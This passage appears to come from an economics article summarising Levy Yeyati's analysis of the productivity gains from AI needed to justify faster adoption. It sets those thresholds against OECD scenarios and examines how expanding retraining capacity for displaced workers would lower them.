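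Whether this is enough depends on how much AI raises productivity. Levy Yeyati compares his thresholds with two OECD scenarios from 2024, which imply gains of 4.1 and 9.4 percent over ten years. The higher gain exceeds the break-even point for welfare at every level of capacity he considered, so on that measure faster adoption is worthwhile even if many workers give up. It is still below the 12.0 percent needed to break even on market output in the main scenario. An estimate based on the working hours people report saving with AI implies a gain of only 1.4 percent, which is too small to justify faster adoption at any of these levels of capacity.

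AI has improved greatly since 2024, and the gains may exceed the OECD's higher figure. But more capable AI would probably also take over more work. If machines eventually do 45 percent of all work, the OECD's higher gain no longer reaches the welfare threshold. Large forecast gains are therefore a reason for speed only if displacement does not grow with them.

Governments could also expand retraining capacity. If it grows by 5 percent a year, the gain needed for welfare to break even falls from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. If capacity is twice as large from the start, the threshold is 3.4 percent, which even the lower OECD scenario exceeds, and the cost that each displaced worker imposes on others in the queue falls by three quarters. Levy Yeyati does not count what the extra places would cost, and a country would need instructors and employers ready before the wave arrives.
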